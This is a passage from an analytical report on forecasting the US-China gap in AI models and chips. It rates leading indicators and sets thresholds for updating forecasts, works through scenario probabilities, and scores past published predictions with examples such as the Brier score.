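4. Someone publishes it often, and soon enough to change a forecast before its deadline.
5. It has been right before.

The table rates the main candidates. The ratings are rough judgements, and the reasons for them follow.

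| Indicator | Moves first | Causal route | Hard to game | Published often | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For models** | | | | | |
| Lag on held-out tests | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Success on long tasks | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Time taken to match a named US model | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Developer's scores minus outside scores | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |
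| Compute per lab | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Largest Chinese training runs | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Overseas rental | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Untested |
| **For hardware** | | | | | |
| HBM output | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Advanced wafer starts | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Equipment imports | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Share of models trained on Chinese chips | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Untested |
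| **Policy and conduct** | | | | | |
| US chip licences | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| US limits on remote access and model outputs | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Untested |
| China's import and export rules | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Untested |
| Release of model weights | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Poor |

Every entry in the last column is weak because the record covers less than four years. When two indicators conflict, the one with the clearer causal route deserves more weight.

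### Test results as early warnings

Held-out tests gave the earliest warning in 2026. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and Kimi K3's weak FrontierMath result in July both pointed to a gap of at least seven months, before the redesigned Artificial Analysis index showed a 12-point gap in October. But this is only one episode, and the redesigned index relied more on private tests, so some of the agreement was to be expected.

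The date of measurement also matters, because the lag grows each day until a Chinese model sets a new record. Comparing lags only on release days avoids this. By Epoch AI's scores and matching rule, Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind at its release in January 2026, K2.6 was 5.0 months behind in April, and K3 was 4.4 months behind in July. This steady narrowing is hard to see in the daily series, because K2.5's lag had grown to about seven months by early March.

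The time Chinese developers took to match a named US model is counted forward from that model's release. Because the match has already happened, this measure requires no assumption about future progress. The rule for what counts as a match must be fixed. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for two well-known OpenAI models.

| US model | First Chinese model to score as high | First within one point |
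|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, after 9.4 months | DeepSeek-V3.2, after 7.5 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, after 8.4 months | Qwen 3.6 Plus, after 7.8 months |

Under the strict rule, Chinese labs caught up with the second model faster than with the first, but under the looser rule they took slightly longer. A forecaster who picks the rule after seeing the scores can find either trend. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had missed GPT-5's score by only 0.06 points before K2.6 met the strict rule.

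Long tasks are harder to game than short questions and closer to the work that would speed up research, but tests of them usually have small samples. K3 completed AISI's main cyber range in one of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would have about a 7 per cent chance of completing it three or more times in ten, so a successor that managed three would not clearly be better. Five successes would be very unlikely without a real improvement. MiniMax-M4's lead over K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench-Science, 43 per cent to 34, is similarly uncertain, because with 70 tasks and one attempt at each, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about eight points.

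The difference between a developer's scores and outside scores is more useful for correcting a forecast than for making one. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's did. The error can also go the other way. In July, scaling01 estimated K3's ECI partly from Moonshot's published results, and the estimate was almost two points below Epoch AI's later score. The comparison is most useful when both parties ran the same test, because a large difference then points to the set-up or to misreporting. When they ran different tests, the difference mostly reflects the developer's choice of tests.

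### Compute as a predictor of models

Compute per lab has the clearest causal link to better models, but its effect is small enough that variation in release dates can hide it. The lag formula implies that halving or doubling the US lead in compute changes the lag by only about three months, and that a drop from ten times to eight would shorten it by one month. Analysts' estimates of a lab's compute are rarely accurate enough to detect a drop that small, and nobody publishes them on a fixed schedule.

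Estimates of the size of the largest training runs are imprecise and incomplete. Epoch AI labels its figure for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 1.5 × 10^25 operations, "Speculative", and its 2026 data include an estimate for Kimi K2.5 but none for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or K2.6. Run size has also been a poor guide to results. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 7.6 times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year after Grok 4, scored slightly higher than it with about 1/86 as much compute.

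Growth in the size of Chinese training runs would be informative, because a lab can't make its runs five times larger every year without more chips. At that rate, Chinese runs would grow from V4 Pro's 10^25 operations in April 2026 to 10^26 around September 2027. K3 was almost certainly well below 10^26, because with 104 billion parameters active per token, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training text to reach it, nearly five times as many as V4 Pro. But Chinese labs may soon have a reason to understate the size of their runs, because Beijing's draft export controls set a limit at 10^26.

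Overseas rental is a more useful indicator over the next year because existing data centres face a licence deadline on 17 February 2027. Rhodium Group describes renting, smuggling and distillation as partial solutions that a new round of US policy could cut off. A lab that rents half its compute would eventually fall three months further behind if it lost all of that rented compute, but a lab that rents a quarter would fall little more than one month further behind. Forecasters therefore need to know what share of its compute each lab rents, and no public source reports that regularly.

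### What predicts Chinese hardware

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best hardware indicator while it limits production. Every extra stack that CXMT makes can go into a chip, since Huawei has logic dies to spare. Chip research firms such as SemiAnalysis estimate HBM output at irregular intervals. CXMT's public listing should also bring regular accounts, though these may not separate HBM from ordinary memory. Teardowns provide a check. Finding Chinese HBM instead of Samsung's or SK Hynix's in a production 960DT would be better evidence than any statement by the company.

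Advanced wafer starts, the number of wafers a factory begins processing on its advanced lines, are the natural measure when logic dies are scarce. Logic dies weren't scarce in 2026, so news that SMIC had expanded its 7 nm lines should barely affect a forecast of Huawei's 950DT output. That will change if HBM supply catches up. SMIC reports its total capacity every quarter, but forecasters have to rely on analysts' estimates for the advanced part.

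Imports of chipmaking equipment are the earliest indicator. Chinese customs publishes monthly trade figures, and ASML reports its sales to China every quarter. These figures are hard to interpret, however. China's purchases of older lithography machines rose sharply before controls tightened, which could mean rapid expansion or stockpiling. A fall could mean that controls are working, that Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled enough, or that Chinese toolmakers have replaced foreign ones. The figures become useful when combined with Chinese toolmakers' sales.

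The share of new Chinese models trained on Chinese chips is an imperfect measure of hardware progress because it depends on policy as well as chip supply. It would rise if Beijing blocked Nvidia imports, even if Huawei made no more chips than before. Market share has the same problem. ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from 39 to 8 per cent and Huawei's would reach 50. If Nvidia's share fell that far because its sales dropped while everyone else's stayed the same, a company with a third of the market would reach half of it without making more chips.

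Labs also have reasons to misreport the chips they use. A Chinese lab can win favour at home by crediting domestic hardware, but it may also want to hide its use of Huawei's chips, which Blablová and Rahman point out exposes a company to possible US sanctions. They also mention unconfirmed rumours that DeepSeek had trained its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Their count of training hardware was published in July 2025 but only ran to the end of 2024, so the newest models in it were already seven months old.

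### Sources and delays

| Indicator | Public source | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on held-out tests | Artificial Analysis; Epoch AI; CAISI | Days for the first, weeks for the others |
| Long tasks | Artificial Analysis; AISI | Days; weeks |
| Matching time | Epoch AI's dated scores | Up to about six weeks after the matching model |
| Developer's scores minus outside scores | Launch posts, set against the testers above | Days to weeks |
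| Compute per lab | Analysts' projections | No schedule |
| Training runs | Labs' technical reports; Epoch AI | None if the lab gives a token count, otherwise months |
| Overseas rental | Commerce Department rules and blacklist notices | None for rules; no series for the amount rented |
| HBM output | SemiAnalysis; CXMT's accounts | Irregular; one to four months |
| Advanced wafer starts | SemiAnalysis; SMIC's results | Irregular; about six weeks after each quarter |
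| Equipment imports | Chinese customs; ASML's results | Two to four weeks |
| Models trained on Chinese chips | Epoch AI's model data | About seven months |
| US chip licences | Congressional records and testimony | Up to a year |
| Chinese trade rules | Ministry of Commerce notices | None |
| Model weights | Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models | None |

### Licences and deliveries

US chip licences are an early indicator, but a chip must go through several more steps before a Chinese lab can use it. On 19 November, a House committee released records of approvals for more than 879,000 chips, almost a year after the first approval. The entries were marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*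 that the number of licensed buyers was growing in July while deliveries stayed negligible.

China's own import rules were one obstacle to H200 shipments. In August Beijing let a limited number through to ByteDance and Tencent, deciding case by case (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. That many H200s would equal about 40,000 B300s, or a ninth of the compute projected for ByteDance's Seed. Customs data would not count the chips kept abroad, even though a Chinese lab could use them.

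By 18 November Nvidia had stopped even its small sales of AI chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Washington could also withdraw the approvals, which are politically vulnerable. All four Chinese companies that the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Deccan Chronicle. Counting approvals as deliveries would have added as many as 350,000 B300-equivalents to estimates of China's supply, considerably more than Chinese firms are thought to acquire in a year.

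Draft rules deserve even less weight than licences. Fudan University describes a US plan that would have based chip licences on how much computing power a buyer wanted. The plan leaked in March 2026, and the government withdrew it without issuing it. US limits on remote access and on model outputs are better signals once they take effect, because they directly restrict access to computing power and training data. But a forecaster should still record the date of the rule and allow several model releases for an effect to appear.

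### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. It required companies to register certain exports from the day of publication until the final list takes effect. These exports include selling ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of its owner to a foreign party.

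*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict a large model that meets any one of three conditions: training compute of at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. Whether a model meets the capability condition depends on the ranking used. No Chinese model would have met it on the Artificial Analysis index in early December, when American companies held all ten top places.

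The draft's exemptions remove much of its immediate effect on the model gap. The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, or foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. Companies would get near-automatic licences to open-source a model, run their own data centres abroad or have chips made abroad, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft also covers design technology for stacked AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), but the licences for having chips made abroad suggest that Beijing expects some Chinese designers to keep needing foreign factories.

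Early practice was permissive. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days after the announcement, an account linked to the broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The same account said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

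Past drafts of China's export controls give little guidance on what comes next. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes a draft that the Ministry of Commerce later brought into force. But a new draft doesn't always mean tighter control. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* describes one from December 2022 that proposed loosening the AI restrictions of 2020.

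Stricter Chinese rules on overseas access to AI models could distort the measured gap without changing what Chinese labs can do. In July, Chinese authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If Beijing imposed such limits, foreign testers might never score China's best models, and the published lag would grow.

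### Whether Chinese labs keep releasing weights

Open-weight releases are easy to observe but hard to interpret. A lab may withhold the weights of its best model because the model has become valuable, because the lab needs revenue, or because the government asked it to. Webster (2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*) notes that people have predicted a forced end to open releases since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, yet the releases have continued. Webster also warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's July call for openness, since Xi asked for security and control in the same speech.

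The record since then is mixed. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was on the Artificial Analysis index in September, and its weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But K3.1 Pro came out without its weights, and MiniMax-M4 is closed. If Chinese labs keep withholding weights, they will have fewer chances to learn from one another, which could slow the weaker labs first.

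### Popular signals that mislead

Many people took the US lead of 2.7 per cent in Arena scores as evidence that the gap had closed, but the lead had been 0.4 per cent a year earlier.

DeepSeek's own launch-day table showed R1 ahead of OpenAI's o1 by 0.6 points on one mathematics test, 0.9 on another and 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified, where 0.3 points is one or two problems out of 500. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites these margins to support a prediction that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard, and says overtaking had become a matter of release timing. OpenAI released a stronger small model eleven days after R1. When State of AI last updated the page, no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena.

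**Parameter counts.** Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, four times as many as the Qwen3-235B reasoning model that Alibaba released two months earlier. It scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), with 144.9 against the smaller model's 145.8.

Downloads measure popularity, which depends heavily on price, size and licence. A small model that runs on a laptop can get more downloads than a better one that needs a data centre. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026, but Qwen 3.5 Plus scored about two points lower on ECI than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was released weeks earlier.

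Announced spending is a poor indicator of future computing power when the necessary parts aren't available. ByteDance has a $7 billion memory supply agreement with CXMT, but the total doesn't show how much of that memory will be high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the deal may not be a breakthrough for Chinese AI chips.

Company roadmaps can be too optimistic or too cautious. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman listed the Ascend 920 as that year's leading Chinese chip because Huawei was due to launch it in the second half, but the 910C's successor turned out to be the 950, in 2026. Huawei later brought the 960DT forward by three quarters.

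Executives' remarks are the least reliable indicator, because the speaker chooses the measure and usually has something to sell. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2025 that China was "very, very close" in AI computing, but a year later Nvidia's lead per chip in 16-bit arithmetic had not shrunk.

### Thresholds for changing a forecast

Seven indicators are good enough to justify changing a forecast when they cross a threshold. The table lists them in rough order of usefulness for each outcome. Crossing a threshold takes a large change because a small one could come from a single release date, a revised index or an analyst's new assumption.

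| Indicator | Narrows the expected gap | Widens the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gap** | | |
| Lag on held-out tests | A new Chinese record-holder is less than 5 months behind on private tests from two testers | It is more than 10 months behind on both |
| Time to match Claude Fable 5.2 on ECI | A Chinese model scores as high by 9 June 2027 | None has by 9 November 2027 |
| Long tasks | A Chinese model completes AISI's 32-step range in at least 5 of 10 attempts by July 2027 | The best Chinese model still completes it at most twice |
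| Overseas rental | Washington licenses the data centres that ByteDance and Alibaba already use | A large lab loses half its total compute |
| Compute per lab | The US lead among the top five labs falls from 10 times to below 5 | It rises above 20 times |
| **Hardware gap** | | |
| HBM output | CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 | It is still at or below 30,000 |
| Equipment imports | None, because a rise may be stockpiling | Yearly spending on foreign tools falls below $19 billion without a matching rise in Chinese tool sales |

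The dates for Fable 5.2 are seven and twelve months after its release. That range includes the eight to nine months that Chinese labs took to match o3 and GPT-5, and the nearly eleven months implied by Moonshot's recent pace. Both scores should come from the same version of ECI.

The two compute thresholds should change the expected lag by about three months, and only for models trained after the change. The rental row is asymmetric because a licence would preserve compute that labs already have, so it should only reverse any allowance a forecaster has made for the November rule.

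The upper HBM threshold is the level SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2028, reached a year early. Even reaching it would mainly bring forward the date when Huawei's output with Chinese memory is about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. The equipment threshold is half of the $38 billion that China spent on foreign tools and services in 2024. New machines take years to start producing finished chips, so crossing this threshold should lower forecasts for about 2029 onwards but barely change those for 2027.

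## Making and scoring a forecast

The question "Will China catch up?" can't be settled because it doesn't specify a measure, date or source. A forecaster can replace it with narrower questions that anyone could answer later from a named source.

### Four questions that can be settled

| Question | Source | If the measure changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Model lag.** Take China's best ECI score on 31 December 2027. How many months earlier was the US record last no more than one point above it? | Epoch AI's data on 15 February 2028, for models released by 31 December 2027 | Take all scores, old and new, from that one file. Void the question if Epoch AI has dropped the index. |
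| **First place.** Will a Chinese company's model rank first, without a tie, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for 30 days in a row by 31 December 2027? | The index's main ranking, using each model's best setting | If a new version appears during the 30 days, the model must lead on both. |
| **Compute per lab.** How many times as much compute will the largest US developer have as the largest Chinese one on 31 December 2027, counting rented chips? | The Center for Technology & Statecraft's estimate, or else Epoch AI's, published by 30 June 2028 | Use one source for both labs. Void the question if neither has published. |
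| **Chip output.** What percentage of Nvidia's 2027 output will Huawei's be, in H100-equivalents? | Epoch AI's latest estimate on 30 June 2028 | Apply Epoch AI's 2026 conversion to its counts of each chip. |

The mid-February date gives Epoch AI about six weeks to score models released in December.

The last column matters because these measures change often. Artificial Analysis went from version 4.1 of its index in June 2026 to version 5 in October. A revision in August moved most models by less than a point and none by more than 2.7, according to Artificial Analysis, but version 5 widened the gap between the leader and the best Chinese model by nine points in a day. Artificial Analysis's Progress Index is a better measure for forecasting a gap in points.

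ECI scores also change after publication. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's older data and 146.5 in its September data. Taking both countries' scores from the same data file prevents a refit of the index from being mistaken for progress by one country.

The compute question has the weakest source, because nobody publishes lab totals on a schedule. Huxiu credits the Center for Technology & Statecraft with the December 2026 estimate that OpenAI has five times as much compute as ByteDance's Seed. National figures are easier to find. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. These shares count chips by location, so China's share leaves out the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad.

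### The model lag at the end of 2027

A forecast can start from the historical lag on ECI, which has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month figure dates from before May 2024, when Epoch AI first found a Chinese model ahead of GPT-4. Recent lags have been shorter. Based on Epoch AI's September scores, the daily lag averaged about six months from 27 January to 15 July 2026 and ranged from 4.4 to 7.7.

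The latest reading is harder to use. Kimi K3 was nine months behind on 5 December, but K3 is probably no longer China's best model. Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4 came out after Epoch AI's September data, so their ECI scores have to be estimated. Three US models have scores on both ECI and version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index:

- Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, and 50 on the Artificial Analysis index.
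- GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and 57.
- Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and 65.

A straight line through these points gives about 164 on ECI for the two Chinese models, which both score 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. US labs passed that level around 1 September, so China's lag on 5 December would be about three months. The estimate is rough because it uses only three points and extends the line below the lowest of them. If the true score is 160, the lag would be 7.4 months.

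By the end of 2027, the gap in points will matter more than either of these lags. Chinese labs still have to gain about ten points to get from 164 to Fable 5.2's 174. If both countries improve by 14 points a year, the lag at the end of 2027 will be about eight months. If the US improves by 20 points a year and China by 14, it will be nine to ten months. The lag could be 13 months or more only if no Chinese model comes within a point of Fable 5.2's score by then.

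Four scenarios cover most of what could happen:

- **Steady lag.** Both countries keep improving at about the usual rate.
- **Renewed convergence.** Chinese labs repeat their gains of spring and October 2026, or US labs wait longer to release their models.
- **Continued widening.** AI speeds up research in US labs more than in Chinese ones.
- **Policy shock.** Chinese labs lose rented compute or access to US models' answers, or Beijing keeps its best models from foreign testers. A trade disruption would also count, and Epoch AI research cited by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October found China more exposed than the US to breaks in the chip supply chain.

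All the probabilities below are illustrative. Each scenario's row shows how likely each lag would be if that scenario came true.

| Scenario | Probability | Under 4 months | 4–6 | 6–8 | 8–10 | 10–13 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lag | 45% | 5% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Renewed convergence | 20% | 45% | 40% | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Continued widening | 20% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 35% | 15% |
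| Policy shock | 15% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| **Combined** | 100% | 11% | 22% | 24% | 22% | 14% | 7% |

The combined row is the average of the scenario rows, weighted by each scenario's probability. For a lag of eight to ten months, the combined probability is 0.45 × 25 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.15 × 25, or about 22 per cent. Spreading the probability evenly within each column gives **a median of 7.4 months and an 80 per cent interval of 3.6 to 12.4 months**.

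The median is close to the historical average because two adjustments roughly cancel out. Recent lags were shorter than average, but Fable 5.2 left Chinese labs with a larger gap to close. The interval is almost as wide as the whole historical range, which is reasonable because one model release could change the forecast by several months.

### Updating on one new reading

Suppose the forecaster is waiting to see whether a Chinese model matches Fable 5.2's ECI score by 9 June 2027. The forecaster first estimates how likely a match would be under each scenario. If a match happens, the forecaster multiplies each estimate by that scenario's earlier probability, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent to get the new probabilities.

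| Scenario | Before | Chance of a match by 9 June | After a match | After no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lag | 45% | 20% | 38% | 47% |
| Renewed convergence | 20% | 60% | 51% | 10% |
| Continued widening | 20% | 5% | 4% | 25% |
| Policy shock | 15% | 10% | 6% | 18% |

If a model matched Fable 5.2 by June, the median lag would fall from 7.4 months to 5.5, and the match would rule out a lag of 13 months or more. Without a match, the median would rise only to 7.9 months, because the forecaster already thought a match unlikely. Writing down the chances in advance makes it harder to treat an expected result as a shock.

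### Huawei's output in 2027

The chip forecast starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's 2026 output equals 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If Nvidia's output grows that fast, it will rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 58 million in 2027.

| Huawei's 2027 output | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
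|---|---|---|
| Falls by a third | 590,000 | 1.0% |
| Stays the same | 880,000 | 1.5% |
| Doubles | 1.76 million | 3.1% |
| Grows 2.5 times | 2.2 million | 3.8% |

Huawei's output could fall because more than a third of its 2026 total depends on a stock of foreign HBM that is running out. It could also grow, because Chinese memory production is rising and Huawei may obtain Korean memory for the 960DT. An illustrative forecast is **a median of 2 per cent, with an 80 per cent interval of 1 to 3.5 per cent**. Huawei would then produce somewhat more computing power than in 2026 but still lose ground to Nvidia.

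This forecast should change more slowly than the one for models. A new Chinese record can cut the model lag by three months in a day, but SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip. Most of the wafers for Huawei's 2027 chips should therefore have entered production by early December 2026.

The model lag will be fairly clear once Epoch AI has scored the models, but Huawei's output may remain disputed long after 2027 ends. IFP's highest estimate for 2026 is less than half of Epoch AI's, so the answer could depend more on the choice of source than on what Huawei does.

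News about model parity should barely change the chip forecast. Stanford HAI's finding that the model gap had "effectively closed" and China Daily's report of a record-low gap would have been about as likely whether Huawei was on course for 1 per cent of Nvidia's output or 4. If such news is 1.1 times as likely when Huawei's share will exceed 3.5 per cent as when it will not, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 10 per cent chance should raise it to 10.9 per cent. News that CXMT had doubled its HBM output would justify a much larger change.

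### How published forecasts have fared

| Forecast | What it assumed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, July 2026: Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027 | Each lab stays on its trend line | Open, but very unlikely |
| scaling01, July 2026: Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's ECI level by 7 March 2027 | China's trend line continues | Open, and may already have come true |
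| Epoch AI, September 2026: the next US record scores 164.5 to 174.1 if released on 12 November | The trend since September 2024 continues | Just inside the range, at 174 |
| State of AI, October 2025: a Chinese lab overtakes the US on a major leaderboard within a year | The gap was down to a matter of release timing | Graded a hit, but a miss by its own stricter test |
| Blablová and Rahman, July 2025: the next generation of Chinese chips might match Western memory bandwidth | Chinese bandwidth keeps growing faster | Wrong |
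| IFP: no Huawei chip comparable to the H200 before the last quarter of 2027 | Huawei keeps to its earlier schedule | Open, but Huawei now plans one for early 2027 |
| McGuire: Huawei makes under 3 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027 | 1 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027 | Open; Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is slightly higher |

The two forecasts from scaling01 seem to have erred in opposite directions. The analyst found that Moonshot had the steepest trend of the leading Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index, and its K3 model was only three points behind Anthropic's best model in July. By December Moonshot was 18 points behind, on a harder version of the index. The forecast had no rule for a new version, so a strict judge might void it. But Moonshot would probably fail on any version, because it was still behind the leader on the old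 one in October and Anthropic has since released a much stronger model.

The same analyst may have underestimated China's progress on ECI. The 90 per cent band for reaching 161, Mythos Preview's estimated score, ran from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. If K3.1 Pro scores about 164, China reached that level by 27 October, two months before the band begins. The refit may also have raised the target. Claude Fable 5 scored 160 when scaling01 wrote and 162.5 in Epoch AI's September data. If Mythos Preview's score rose as much, it is now about 163.5, almost level with K3.1 Pro's estimated score. The forecast named both Mythos Preview and a score of 161, so the result might now depend on which is used as the target.

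The result fell just inside the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90 per cent range. Such a range should contain about nine results in ten, so one result at the edge is weak evidence that US progress has accelerated.

### A hit that depended on the wording

The venture capital firm Air Street Capital makes predictions in its annual *State of AI Report* and grades them a year later. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) summarised one prediction as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." The full wording required a Chinese lab to overtake the US-dominated frontier on a "major leaderboard", such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis.

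State of AI then set a stricter test in an essay published before the grading. The model had to lead on broad ability, so a win on a narrow task would not count. It also had to keep its lead through routine leaderboard updates.

In October 2026, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) nevertheless graded the prediction a hit, because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's WebDev board in July. The grading note acknowledges that this lead was on only one task, web development, and was neither overall nor sustained. The prediction's original wording was loose enough to allow the grade, but the prediction failed the later, stricter test.

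The publisher counts two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. Regrading this one as a miss would leave only one hit. Since 2018, 48 per cent of its 69 graded predictions have been hits. None of the predictions came with a published probability, so readers can't tell how confident the publisher was in the ones that missed.

A forecast can get the direction right and still be scored a miss because its deadline was too early. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It graded that prediction a miss, but US controls later covered both Korean memory and TSMC's work for Chinese customers.

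### The Brier score

Forecasts with probabilities can be scored more precisely. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

Suppose that in October 2025 one forecaster gave the State of AI prediction a 30 per cent chance and another gave it 60 per cent.

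| Forecast | Score if it counts as a hit | Score if it counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The second forecaster wins if the web development result counts, and the first wins if it doesn't. The facts are the same in both cases, so the scores mostly measure how each forecaster interpreted the question.

Forecasters can score a forecast of a number, such as the lag in months, by turning it into yes-or-no questions. The worked forecast gives a 21 per cent chance that the lag will be at least ten months, which would score 0.62 if that happened and 0.04 if it didn't. One score is weak evidence of skill, so forecasters usually average many. Averaging helps less when the questions are closely related, as with China's lag and its place on a leaderboard, because one strong Chinese model could decide both.

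### Common errors

The first common error is to extrapolate from one release. Kimi K3 scored 6.3 ECI points more than Kimi K2.6, which was 87 days older. At that rate, 27 points a year, Moonshot would match Fable 5.2 in early March 2027. At the slower rate scaling01 estimated from a longer series of models, it would take until the end of September. The same error can exaggerate the US lead. Anthropic's record rose by eight points in the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, or about 42 points a year. If that continued, the US would reach about 220 by the end of 2027, roughly 40 points above the usual trend.

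Forecasters can also make a wrong forecast look right by changing the measure midway. Someone who predicted in September that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index would stay below ten points was right on version 4.3 in late October and wrong on version 5. A forecaster who can choose the version after seeing both results can claim to have been right. Switching from the index to ECI when the index no longer supports the forecast has the same effect.

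The last is to treat a model's release date as the date its developer first had that capability. If K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5, China took at most 4.6 months to match a model that the US released on 9 June. But Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview, which was about as capable, on 7 April. Counting from then gives up to 6.7 months, and counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff had a model of that name, gives up to eight months. Chinese labs may hold models back too. The four questions above use public release dates because outsiders can check them. Their answers therefore describe the gap between the models people can use, which may differ by months from the gap between what the labs can build.
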